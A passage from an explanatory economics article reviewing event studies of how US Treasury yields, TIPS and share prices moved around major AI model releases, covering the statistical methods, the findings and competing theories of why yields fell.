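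A study could start earlier if it counted research papers as events. Christensen and Rudebusch considered two Google announcements, of the language model LaMDA in May 2021 and of PaLM in April 2022, but left them out because they attracted little notice outside the field. However, a few well-informed traders may have learned a lot from such papers, and a study that starts with ChatGPT misses any resulting effect on prices.

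The choice of models also affects the result. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 models, 23 of them open. Yields fall around the releases of closed models, but the average change across all 47 releases is close to zero.

### Dating it

A model can have several plausible release dates. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025, while Christensen and Rudebusch use 11 December 2024, when it first became available according to Google's records. If the December date is right, even a window that starts 30 trading days before 30 January misses the release. For OpenAI's o1, Andrews and Farboodi use the September 2024 preview and Björkegren uses the December 2024 full version, both of which are reasonable choices.

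Some people also learn about a model before its release. The evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days early, and government institutes in the US and Britain tested o1 in advance. Björkegren notes that odds for GPT-5's release week on Polymarket, a betting site, began to move four days before the release.

Investors can also react late. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the sharp fall in Nvidia's share price that commentators attributed to it came on 27 January. A study that covers only the day before and the day after R1's release would miss the fall.

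### Choosing the asset

Andrews and Farboodi mainly study government bonds, whose payments don't depend on company profits. They use daily yields on ordinary zero-coupon bonds of one to thirty years and on TIPS of two to twenty years.

The ratio between the prices of the two kinds of bond gives additional information. Suppose an ordinary bond costs $60 and an inflation-protected one costs $75, and both mature in ten years. If investors learn of a new 10% chance of human extinction, the prices fall to $54 and $67.50, and the ordinary bond still costs 80% as much as the other. The same happens if they see a new chance of such abundance that money no longer matters. So if the ratio changes, investors must also have changed their minds about something else, such as inflation.

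Shares are more useful for finding out who will profit. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's share price moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models. They compared the returns of the most and least exposed companies around 29 releases. Subtracting one group's return from the other's removes much of the effect of news that moves the whole stock market. This includes news of faster economic growth, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of such news well.

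### Choosing the event window

The event window is the set of days over which a researcher measures the price change. Christensen and Rudebusch use three days, from the day before a release to the day after. Andrews and Farboodi use 31 or 61 trading days, centered on the release. A longer window catches leaks and slow reactions, but it also contains more unrelated news.

A short calculation shows how much this noise matters. If daily yield changes are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the change over *n* days has a standard deviation of σ√*n*. The average of *N* separate windows then has a standard error of

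σ × √(*n* / *N*)

Christensen and Rudebusch's averages and test statistics imply that σ for the ten-year Treasury yield is about 6.4 basis points outside AI windows and 6.1 inside them. The table uses 6.4 and assumes 30 releases whose windows do not overlap.

| Window | Standard deviation of the change in one window | Standard error of the average | Average change needed for significance at the 5% level |
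|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 11 basis points | 2.0 | 4 |
| 31 days | 36 basis points | 6.5 | 13 |
| 61 days | 50 basis points | 9.1 | 18 |

For ten-year TIPS, σ is about 5.3 basis points, so all of these figures are about a sixth smaller.

The best window depends on how quickly investors react. Suppose a study covers 30 releases, and a typical release lowers the yield by 10 basis points. If the whole fall happens within three days, a three-day window measures it with a standard error of 2 basis points, so the effect is clear. If the fall is spread evenly over 31 days, a three-day window captures only about 1 basis point of it, too little to distinguish from noise. A 31-day window captures all 10, but its standard error is 6.5, so the study would probably still miss the effect.

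Christensen and Rudebusch defend short windows by arguing that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to form a view quickly. They accept that AI's consequences are harder to work out than those of a central bank decision, but they worry more about unrelated news in a longer window. Andrews and Farboodi argue that leaks justify a longer window. A three-day window seems safer for showing that yields react at all, while longer windows are better for measuring the full size of a slow reaction.

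Researchers should ideally choose the event window before they look at the data. Andrews and Farboodi report results for both of their windows, and note that most of the movement in yields seems to start 10 to 15 days before a release, which could justify concentrating on the shorter window. But if researchers pick a window because yields moved a lot inside it, chance results will look significant too often.

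### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Borri and colleagues estimate each share's normal return from its behavior between 250 and 30 trading days before a release. For bonds, a simple alternative is to assume that yields would not have changed without the release. This works well over three days but badly over 61. From January 2020 to September 2025, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by an average of 0.24 basis points a day outside AI windows, which adds up to less than one basis point over three days but about 15 over 61.

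Long windows also overlap. Andrews and Farboodi's 30 windows of 61 days add up to 1,830 days, but their study period has only about 800 trading days. In 2025, when the four companies released models on 16 dates, a typical trading day fell in about four windows. Only 13 non-overlapping windows would fit in the whole period, and using 13 instead of 30 would raise the standard error in the table's last row from 9 to 14 basis points.

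Björkegren handles overlap with a regression, which Andrews and Farboodi adopted:

Δ*y*ₜ = Σ_τ Σⱼ αⱼ × 1(*t* = τ + *j*) + εₜ

Δ*y*ₜ is the change in the yield on trading day *t*. The sums run over every release date τ and every relative day *j*, from 30 days before a release to 30 days after. The term 1(*t* = τ + *j*) equals 1 if day *t* is *j* days after release τ, and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates αⱼ, the typical change in yields *j* days after a release. εₜ is the error term.

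For example, 26 February 2025 came two days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one day before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. If we ignore other releases, the regression models that day's change in the yield as α₂ + α₋₁ plus noise. It can estimate the two coefficients separately because other days fall two days after one release but not one day before another.

Adding up the daily estimates gives the total change by day *l*:

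β_*l* = α₋₃₀ + α₋₂₉ + … + α_*l*

Björkegren also includes a constant, which removes the average trend in yields. Andrews and Farboodi leave out the constant and compare their estimates with results for randomly drawn dates, which contain a similar trend.

The regression assumes that every release has the same effect and that effects add up. If GPT-4 moved yields far more than Grok 1.5 did, the estimates can mix up the effects of different days. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this problem but think an imperfect correction is better than ignoring the overlap. Christensen and Rudebusch largely avoid it because their 26 three-day windows barely overlap, covering 75 different days out of a possible 78. They compare the average yield change on those days with the average on all other days.

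Unrelated news is harder to remove. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out, and bank failures move bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi check whether their results hold when they drop any one, two or three releases. They also control for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Björkegren uses the same controls but warns that AI releases may affect them, in which case including them removes part of the effect the study is trying to find.

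### Allowing for disappointing releases

Averaging yield changes across releases can hide investors' reactions, because responses to good and disappointing releases can cancel out. If good releases lower yields by 10 basis points and disappointing ones raise them by 10, the average change over equal numbers of each is zero.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore sort the releases by how a forecast changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecast is for when someone will first announce a general AI system, which must pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The regression then estimates a separate set of αⱼ for each group.

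This sorting is rough because a tiny change in the forecast counts as much as a large one, and some of the change may have nothing to do with the release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so the 31-day windows for the two models share 29 days. The forecast changes in those windows are therefore very weak evidence of which model impressed people.

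Andrews and Farboodi also use the size of the forecast changes. They rank the releases by change in yield and by change in forecast, then test whether the two rankings agree more than random ones would. The test treats the 30 releases as separate observations, but neighboring releases share much of the same data, so it may overstate the significance of any agreement.

### Testing whether the result is due to chance

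The usual formulas for statistical significance can be unreliable with so few events. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value 5% of the time, but Björkegren's missed it 8–9% of the time when he tried his method on random dates. The tests below instead compare the actual result with results from rearranged data. Each gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if AI releases had no effect and the test's assumptions hold.

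In their permutation test, Andrews and Farboodi draw 5,000 sets of random dates and run the same regression on each. If 50 of these sets show a larger fall in yields than the real dates do, the p-value is about 2%, because the test also counts equally extreme rises. Each random set has the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real list. Otherwise, a general fall in yields in 2025 could look like an effect of AI, because more than half of the releases came that year.

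This test assumes that release dates are as good as random within each year. The assumption would fail if companies timed releases to coincide with other events that move yields. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi repeat the test with random dates drawn only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, bond auctions or big technology conferences. The assumption also fails if companies respond to one another's releases. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week. Random dates tend to be less bunched, so results based on them may vary too little and make the result for the actual release dates look more unusual than it is.

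**Time-shift test.** Andrews and Farboodi keep the real release dates but shift the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction, rerunning the regression for each shift. If AI releases affect yields, the result should be stronger with the unshifted data than with the shifted data. Bunched releases are not a problem because the gaps between them stay the same.

In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, Harris (2020) developed a version of this test for data in which each value resembles the ones before it. Standard tests often give wrong results on such data because they assume that observations are independent, as Yuan and Shou (2024) also explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*. In Harris's simulations, a standard test usually found a link between two unrelated series. His test found a false link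 in only 10 of 1,000 cases, and it detected a real link in 869 of 1,000.

The test must account for neighboring shifts giving similar results. With shifts of up to 199 days each way, there are 399 alignments, but the p-value formula divides by 200. If the true alignment gives the largest fall, the p-value is 2 × 1/200, or 1%. Harris proved that dividing by the full number of alignments can produce up to twice as many false positives as intended. Dividing by 200 is safer, but it makes the test miss more real effects.

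The time-shift test assumes that daily yield changes follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period, rather than that release dates are random. This is doubtful, because the Fed was raising interest rates in early 2023 and cutting them in late 2024. The test also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi dropped eight of their 30 dates. A weak result from this test is therefore not strong evidence that yields didn't react.

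**Correction for testing many maturities.** Andrews and Farboodi report results for seven maturities of ordinary bonds and five of TIPS. If these were 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The actual chance is lower because yields tend to move together, but still well above 5%.

For each set of random dates or each shift, they record the largest rise and the largest fall among the 12 yields. They then compare the largest actual fall with the largest falls in the rearranged data. This method needs no assumptions beyond those of the underlying test, and it accounts for how closely the yields move together. But because it compares changes in basis points, the most volatile maturities have the most influence.

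The correction covers only the choice of bond. Andrews and Farboodi have changed their method in other ways since the first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). That version took simple averages over 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and looked at the 15 trading days before and after each one. Seven of the 30 releases on the current list came after it appeared in July 2025, so they offer a small independent check on its findings.

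### Interpreting a reaction

An event study measures how markets respond to the unexpected part of the news. Suppose the ten-year yield will be 10 basis points higher if a company's next model is impressive than if it is mediocre, and investors think there is an 80% chance that it will be impressive. The yield already reflects most of the good news, so it rises by only 2 basis points if the model is impressive and falls by 8 if it is mediocre. If investors had been certain that the model would be impressive, its release would not have moved the yield at all.

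If investors' 80% estimate is right, the average reaction over many such releases is zero, because 0.8 × 2 equals 0.2 × 8. The importance of AI to investors therefore cannot by itself explain a consistent fall or rise in yields. Investors may have been repeatedly surprised in the same direction, which is possible over a few years but becomes less plausible as the number of releases grows. Alternatively, other news may have tended to arrive at the same time, or the result may be due to chance.

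A reaction also doesn't prove that investors understood the news. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out that the method can detect highly unusual price changes but not whether they were rational. In September 2008, an old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced online, and some investors mistook it for new. The parent company's share price fell by as much as 76% within minutes. An event study would have detected this large reaction even though the bankruptcy was old news.

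A reaction in yields also does not show what caused it, because yields depend on growth forecasts, fear of extinction and much else. Other prices can help narrow down the cause. If yields fell because AI had made government debt seem safer, for example, the cost of insuring that debt against default should have fallen around the same dates.

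## What event studies of AI news have found

Long-term US bond yields have tended to fall around the release of major AI models. Under the growth formula, yields should rise if investors see each new model as a sign of faster growth. Several groups of economists have measured the fall, and its size and reliability depend on which releases they include and how many days around each one they examine.

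### Yields around 30 releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper has the most detailed results, covering 30 release dates for models from four companies. On average, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. Long-term TIPS yields fell too.

MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, mistakenly reports that bond prices fell. They rose, by about 1% for a ten-year zero-coupon bond whose yield fell by 10 basis points.

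The fall is clearest for longer bonds. With a 31-day window, the permutation test gives p-values of 0.01 or less for ordinary bonds with maturities of five to thirty years, and 0.02 or less for TIPS with maturities of five to twenty years. For one-year bonds the p-value is 0.16, so the change could easily be due to chance.

Those figures treat each bond separately. The table gives the p-values after correcting for the fact that Andrews and Farboodi tested 12 bonds. It also splits the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later.

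| Releases | Window | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 31 days | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 61 days | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| General AI expected sooner (17) | 31 days | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| General AI expected sooner (17) | 61 days | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| General AI expected later (13) | 31 days | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| General AI expected later (13) | 61 days | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only the permutation test with the 31-day window gives a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. If there is no reason to prefer one window, correcting for the use of two means doubling the smaller p-value from each test, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence that yields react to AI releases in general is therefore suggestive but not strong. The time-shift results are weaker partly because that test can use only 22 of the releases.

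### Whether forecasters expected general AI sooner

The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases around which the Metaculus forecast moved closer. Doubling the smaller p-value gives 0.014 for the permutation test and 0.06 for the time-shift test. Around the other 13 releases, yields changed less and never significantly.

A statistically significant fall in yields around one set of releases and an insignificant fall around another don't prove that the two falls differ. Suppose yields fall by 15 basis points around one set and 6 around the other, each with a standard error of 6. Only the larger fall is significant, but the difference of 9 basis points has a standard error of about 8.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

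Andrews and Farboodi provide better evidence of a difference by ranking the releases on change in yield and on change in forecast. Yields fell more when the forecast moved closer by a larger amount. With 31-day windows, the correlation between the rankings is 0.50 for ten-year ordinary bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The corrected p-value is 0.003, though overlapping windows probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. When they measure yields over 61 days, the correlations drop to 0.15 and 0.22, and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

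Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that seemed to be bad news about progress, which is puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest these releases may not have been bad news overall. They looked at another Metaculus question, about the probability of human-level AI before 2040. Around the 13 releases, that probability rose three times and fell once, with an average increase of 0.5 percentage points. Around the other 17, it rose seven times and fell once, with an average increase of 1.3 points.

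So the 13 releases may have been mildly good news, which would explain why yields didn't rise. But the forecast had already passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to increase after that, so nearly all of the difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. It is weak evidence of how forecasters saw later models.

### Checks on the result

The size of the fall hardly changed when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single release. Leaving out two or three of the 17 releases never reversed the direction of the result, but some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

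Yields at longer maturities still fell significantly around the 17 releases after controlling for other economic news. They also did so when the random comparison dates were drawn only from dates of other events that might move yields. These checks make it less likely that yields fell only because AI companies tend to release models near other events that lower yields.

Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the 17 releases. Around the other 13, the extra yield on corporate bonds over government bonds rose significantly. The dollar fell slightly, but mostly by no more than chance would explain. The cost of insuring US government debt against default mostly moved as it did around random dates, and investors traded about as many Treasury bonds as usual.

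Ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS with the same maturity. The ratio between their prices rose most for long bonds, and the rise was at least marginally significant for maturities of nine years or more. A change in the perceived chance of extinction or unlimited abundance would not affect this ratio, so it can't fully explain the fall in yields. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation in the long run.

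### What changed from the 2025 version

The original version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI*, found an average fall of more than 12 basis points around 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. Over 31 days, the p-values for bonds of ten years or more were between 0.02 and 0.032, without a correction for testing several maturities. Over 11 days, the fall was not significant, with p-values between 0.11 and 0.121.

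That version also tested whether yields moved more than usual in either direction. They did not, though they tended to fall. This surprised the economists, who had expected important AI news to cause unusually large movements with no consistent direction. The result makes it harder to argue that model releases are major news for bond investors.

The 2026 version drops the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds the launch of ChatGPT and extends the list to the end of 2025. It also replaces simple averages with a regression that allows for overlapping windows. *Pricing Transformative AI* had left out 2025 because of tariff announcements and other US policy changes that year, but 16 of the 30 dates now come from 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, for example, less than two weeks after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

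The fall around releases that brought the Metaculus forecast closer appears in 2025 and in both earlier periods, though the estimates for each period are imprecise.

### Open and closed models

The result depends heavily on which AI companies a study includes. In Björkegren's study of 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, long-term yields fell around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open-weight ones. The table shows his estimates for thirty-year bonds over 31 days, relative to the general trend in yields.

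| | Ordinary bonds, basis points | p-value | TIPS, basis points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | −13 to −18 | 0.01 or below | −7 to −10 | 0.03–0.16 |
| Open models | +11 to +15 | 0.04–0.08 | +7 to +9 | 0.08–0.19 |
| Difference | 27–30 | Below 0.01 | 15–18 | 0.01–0.04 |

Björkegren objects that the falls in yields reported in the original findings add up to a large total. If the average fall applied to every release in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, AI news would have lowered long-term yields by about 1.5 percentage points in two years, when those yields averaged only about 4.25%. A fall of 10 basis points for each of the 30 releases now on their list would total three percentage points. Yields rose over the period as a whole, so some other force would have had to push them up by more than that. Björkegren's own results would lessen this problem, because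 the rises and falls nearly cancel out across all 47 models.

The fall around closed models and the difference between closed and open models hold up well in Björkegren's checks. The rise around open models is less reliable because it is often hard to distinguish from the general trend, including when he controls for other news or uses windows of only five days on each side.

Andrews and Farboodi also ran their analysis with 14 added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight at the time. Yields still fell around releases that brought the Metaculus forecast closer, but the result was less statistically significant. This does not contradict Björkegren, because more than two-thirds of the 44 dates in the larger sample still come from the original four companies.

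The two papers disagree more clearly about forecasts. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in thirty-year yields between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. A model's performance and its distance from the best existing model made no meaningful difference either. Progress in open and closed models could have opposite effects on yields, which could hide a link with the forecasts when the two are combined, so he looked at them separately. The estimates suggest that good news about progress lowers yields more around closed releases, but he calls them extremely imprecise.

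### Adding up three-day changes

Christensen and Rudebusch ask whether AI news can explain the rise in r\* since 2020. They use a method that Hillenbrand developed to study Fed meetings. It adds up the changes in an interest rate on days inside the event windows and leaves out all other days. If the total is close to the overall change in the rate, the changes on the other days must have roughly cancelled out.

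Fed meetings show how the method works. From July 1997 to December 2019, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 0.65 basis points a day during three-day windows around the meetings, or about 3.6 percentage points over 558 days. It fell by only about half a point over the other 5,055 days combined. From January 2020 to September 2025, the yield fell by about 1.4 points inside the windows and rose by about 3.6 points outside them.

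Christensen and Rudebusch use 26 AI release dates up to September 2025. The next table shows the change in basis points in each of their four estimates of r\*, from that estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

| Model | All days | AI windows | Budget news windows | Fed meeting windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | +96 | −27 | +17 | −31 |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | +147 | −35 | +34 | −39 |
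| TIPS-only | +123 | −26 | +18 | −16 |
| TIPS-only with liquidity adjustment | +100 | −23 | +21 | −6 |

AI releases evidently did not produce an immediate rise in r\*. On average, the estimates fell by 28 basis points inside the AI windows but rose by 116 overall, so they rose by 144 on other days. The declines are spread fairly evenly across the releases. They are significant at the 10% level for three of the four estimates, but at the 5% level only for the TIPS-only estimate.

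Bond yields fell by more than r\* did. The average daily changes add up to a fall of about one percentage point in both the ten-year Treasury yield and the ten-year TIPS yield, with 95% confidence intervals from roughly zero to two points. The fall in r\* accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the fall in the TIPS yield. The rest must come from changes in the extra yield investors demand for holding these bonds, or in the short-term rates they expect over the next five years.

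Such a total includes the effects of everything else that happened on the same days. xAI released its first Grok model on 3 November 2023, two days after a Fed meeting and on the same day as a monthly US jobs report. Even a three-day window can't separate the effects of such events.

Still, the agreement between short and long windows strengthens the case that yields react to AI releases. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 3.8 basis points per release in the three-day windows. A 10-basis-point fall spread evenly over 31 days would amount to only about 1 basis point in three days, so unrelated news earlier or later in the long windows is unlikely to explain the whole result. The long windows show that the fall lasted for weeks.

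The two studies are not independent, however, because they share 25 release dates. Other news that happened to fall on those dates could affect both. More short-window studies of the same releases would do little to solve this problem.

### Share prices

New AI models seem to have had little consistent effect on the stock market as a whole. MIT Sloan reported modest increases in the S&P 500 around the releases in the earlier sample. In the larger 2026 sample, Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around random dates, except for short periods early in the event window.

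This is weak evidence that AI releases don't matter to Nvidia, because its share price is so volatile. If the price typically moved by 3% a day, the average return over 30 separate 61-day windows would have a standard error of about 4.3%. The shares would have to rise by an average of more than 8% per release for the effect to be clear.

Comparisons between companies are more revealing. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of each US company's work generative AI could affect, based on its employees' jobs. Programmers' work is highly exposed, for example, while health care jobs are much less so. The paper calculated the return from buying shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and betting against the least exposed fifth.

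According to *AI and Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), this strategy would have earned 0.44% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. In the revised paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues put the total return at 5%. The effect was stronger for companies with more data and separate from the effect of selling AI products. Investors apparently expected generative AI to make some workforces more profitable. But the result covers only one two-week period, and other news could have favored the same companies.

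Borri and colleagues found a similar pattern across 29 releases of leading models. Over five trading days around a release, the companies whose share prices moved most closely with growth in AI use outperformed the least exposed companies by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known patterns in share returns reduced the difference to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The reaction to less advanced models was weaker.

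Borri and colleagues found that the most exposed companies outperformed by about 0.6% a week over the whole period, and still by 0.34% a week when weeks with major model releases were left out. Investors may have been learning about AI from many sources, or demanding a higher return for holding shares that depend on it.

The best-known share price reaction to an AI model is probably Nvidia's fall a week after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, a record, amid doubts about how much companies needed to spend on AI. Even if R1 caused the fall, it was not necessarily a forecast of slower growth, because cheaper AI could hurt a chipmaker while helping the companies that use it.

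The episode also shows that one model's effect can fall within another's event window. Andrews and Farboodi left DeepSeek off their main list, but Nvidia's fall came three trading days before their date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and four before OpenAI's o3-mini. Without a separate event for DeepSeek's R1, their regression treats the fall as part of the typical movement before those releases.

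### Releases in 2026

There is less evidence about models released in 2026. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) also found that the ten-year Treasury yield fell around AI releases, but it used only 17 events. Borri and colleagues' share price data end in March 2026.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, published in mid-2026 by the bond investment firm PIMCO, covers 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released models. Andrews and Farboodi list only 36 dates for those companies from January 2023 to December 2025, so PIMCO's count probably includes some 2026 models.

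PIMCO studied the five-year real forward rate starting five years ahead. This rate rose by roughly one percentage point over the whole period but fell by a total of about one point on the release days. The average fall was 2.3 basis points per release, close to the 2.4 that Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply for the same rate over three-day windows.

Neither result is conclusive. PIMCO did not report testing whether the fall could be due to chance, and Christensen and Rudebusch's estimate for this rate was not statistically significant. Real yields then rose sharply between June and October 2026. An event study of those months would help test whether yields still fall around AI releases when they are rising quickly overall.

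## Explaining why bond yields fell around AI releases

Long-term US bond yields fell by roughly 10 basis points on average around major AI releases. Under the growth formula, yields should have risen if investors saw each new model as a sign of faster growth. Economists have proposed several explanations, which differ even on whether the releases made investors more or less optimistic about growth.

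### Slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall in yields with a simple model in which one typical household, whose consumption follows that of the whole economy, sets bond prices. In this model, real yields can fall when the household lowers its growth forecast, becomes less certain about growth, or decides that an extreme outcome that would make money useless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, is less likely.

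To tell these causes apart, Andrews and Farboodi use real forward rates that start ten years ahead. For a forward rate that covers *n* years, the model gives approximately

change in forward rate = θ × Δ*g* + Δδ − ½θ²*n* × Δ*V*

Here Δ*g* is the change in expected annual growth, Δδ is the change in the annual chance of an extreme outcome, and Δ*V* is the change in investors' uncertainty about long-run growth, measured as a variance. Only the uncertainty term depends on *n*. If a release made investors less certain, forward rates that cover more years would fall further.

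The fall was almost the same whether the forward rate covered one year or ten. The fall averaged 0.098 percentage points per release relative to other dates, and only 1.3% of the sets of random dates gave a larger one. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty played little part. With θ = 2, the average release therefore lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts.

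Over 30 releases, these figures add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth or 2.93 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome, and both are hard to believe. An investor who expected 2% growth before ChatGPT would have expected about 0.5% by the end of 2025. The annual chance of an extreme outcome could have fallen by 2.93 points only if it had been at least 2.93% beforehand, or 26% per decade. The real forward rate for years 11–30 was about 1.5% in January 2023, so without this risk it would have been −1.4%.

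The totals are probably too high. The 61-day windows often overlap, so multiplying the average change by 30 counts some of the same falls several times. Only 13 separate windows fit into the period, and multiplying by 13 gives 0.6 points of growth or 1.3 points of risk, which are still large changes. Andrews and Farboodi say that their estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

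The direction of the change is also hard to explain. Yields fell most when Metaculus forecasters came to expect general AI sooner, so investors would have to believe that faster AI progress means slower economic growth, or a lower chance of extinction or abundance. Some might believe this, for example if a new model seemed easier to control than they had feared. Forecasts of extreme outcomes could test this explanation, but few people make them. Only 144 people had answered Metaculus's question about when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year by June 2026, compared with over 1,900 for its question about general AI.

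Bond prices provide a better test. An extreme outcome would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) equally worthless, so a lower chance of such an outcome should raise both prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS around AI releases, so a lower chance of extreme outcomes can't be the only cause of the gains. It could still explain the entire fall in TIPS yields if something else, such as lower expected inflation, explains the extra gain on ordinary bonds.

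Fear of a lesser disaster would fit a fall in yields more naturally. If AI might leave people much poorer without killing them, faster progress gives them a reason to hold safe bonds. In the earlier example with θ = 2, a disaster that halves consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable. Investors would then need to raise its probability over the next decade by only a third of a percentage point to lower the ten-year yield by 10 basis points. Thirty such increases would raise the probability by 10 percentage points in total, which is pessimistic but not absurd. Andrews and Farboodi mention that hedging, as in Chen's model, could similarly raise the prices of bonds and AI shares together.

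### Gains that bypass bondholders

The people who buy safe bonds might not get richer when the economy grows, even though a typical household does. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI automates most human labor, and people who live on their wages can't invest in risky assets. According to the paper, as quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Because their savings go into safe assets, the safe interest rate in the model falls to near zero even though growth reaches 11%.

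The growth formula can produce this result if *g* is the growth of bondholders' own consumption. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, a safe rate of zero means they expect to consume 1% less each year. If they start with half of all consumption and the total grows by 11%, everyone else's consumption must grow by 23% in the first year.

People who expect to become that much richer would normally want to borrow at a rate of zero, which would push the rate back up. For the rate to stay at zero, something must limit their borrowing. Lenders might restrict how much they can borrow, or the risk of AI shares might make them cautious.

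PIMCO favors a related explanation, in which households save more because they are unsure whether they will keep their jobs. It contrasts AI with the technology of the late 1990s, which raised the incomes of many workers. It argues that today's share prices suggest a smaller group of owners will receive most of the gains from AI.

Andrews and Farboodi's test could miss this kind of uncertainty. Their model has a single household, so it leaves out the risk that some people will lose their jobs while others prosper. If that risk lowered all distant forward rates by the same amount, the model would wrongly imply slower growth.

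A bigger problem for Maresca's explanation is that it accounts for the direction of the fall in yields better than its size. The abstract on Marginal Revolution describes the effect on yields as negative but muted at all maturities, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. If the prospect of transformative AI lowers yields only slightly in total, one new model should have almost no effect.

This explanation also predicts that people who depend on wages will save more as AI improves. If surveys showed that workers in jobs exposed to AI were not saving more, the explanation would look weak. Many of these workers own few bonds directly, but pension funds and banks buy bonds with their money.

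### A race for wealth

Maresca's earlier paper has the opposite result. Maresca assumes that AI replaces all human labor on arrival and that richer households gain control of more of the AI workers. Household *i*'s share is proportional to

(*k*ᵢ / *K*)^λ

where *k*ᵢ is the capital it owns, *K* is the average, and λ measures how much wealth matters. With λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor. With λ = 0, everyone gets the same amount.

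Every household then saves more to get ahead of the others, although they can't all succeed. More saving usually lowers interest rates. In this model it lowers the return on productive capital, but bond rates rise because bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI labor. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that share and wants a higher interest rate to make up for it.

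Suppose capital earns 3% a year, and investors see a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives next year. If $100 of capital would then give its owner control of AI labor worth $200 today, that chance adds $10 to the value of holding the capital. Investors would therefore not lend $100 for less than about $13 in interest.

Maresca assumes that productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when AI arrives, and takes the probable arrival dates from Metaculus and from Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16% with λ = 1, compared with about 3% with λ = 0, where there is no competition over AI labor. Both cases include the jump in growth, so most of the increase comes from the competition.

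The result depends heavily on treating bonds and capital differently. If a household's total wealth determined its share, lenders would give up nothing and the extra interest would disappear.

The event studies count against a strong race for wealth, which should make one-year yields rise on news of faster progress. One-year yields instead fell around the 17 releases that brought the forecast arrival of general AI closer. The p-value was 0.02 for a 31-day window, before correcting for tests on several bonds. However, the Federal Reserve strongly influences one-year yields, so they may be a poor measure of what households want.

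Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks. The papers differ mainly in who can buy AI capital. If everyone can, competition for it raises interest rates, but if workers can't, they buy safe bonds instead and rates fall.

### Gains that go to people who save more

Interest rates can also fall without workers becoming poorer. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy in which AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Workers' share of total income falls, but their wages never do, because companies also invest in other equipment that makes workers more productive.

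Owners value wealth for its own sake in this model, as well as for what it can buy. If *W* is their wealth and *s* is the strength of this motive, the long-run real interest rate is

*r* = ρ / (1 + *sW*)

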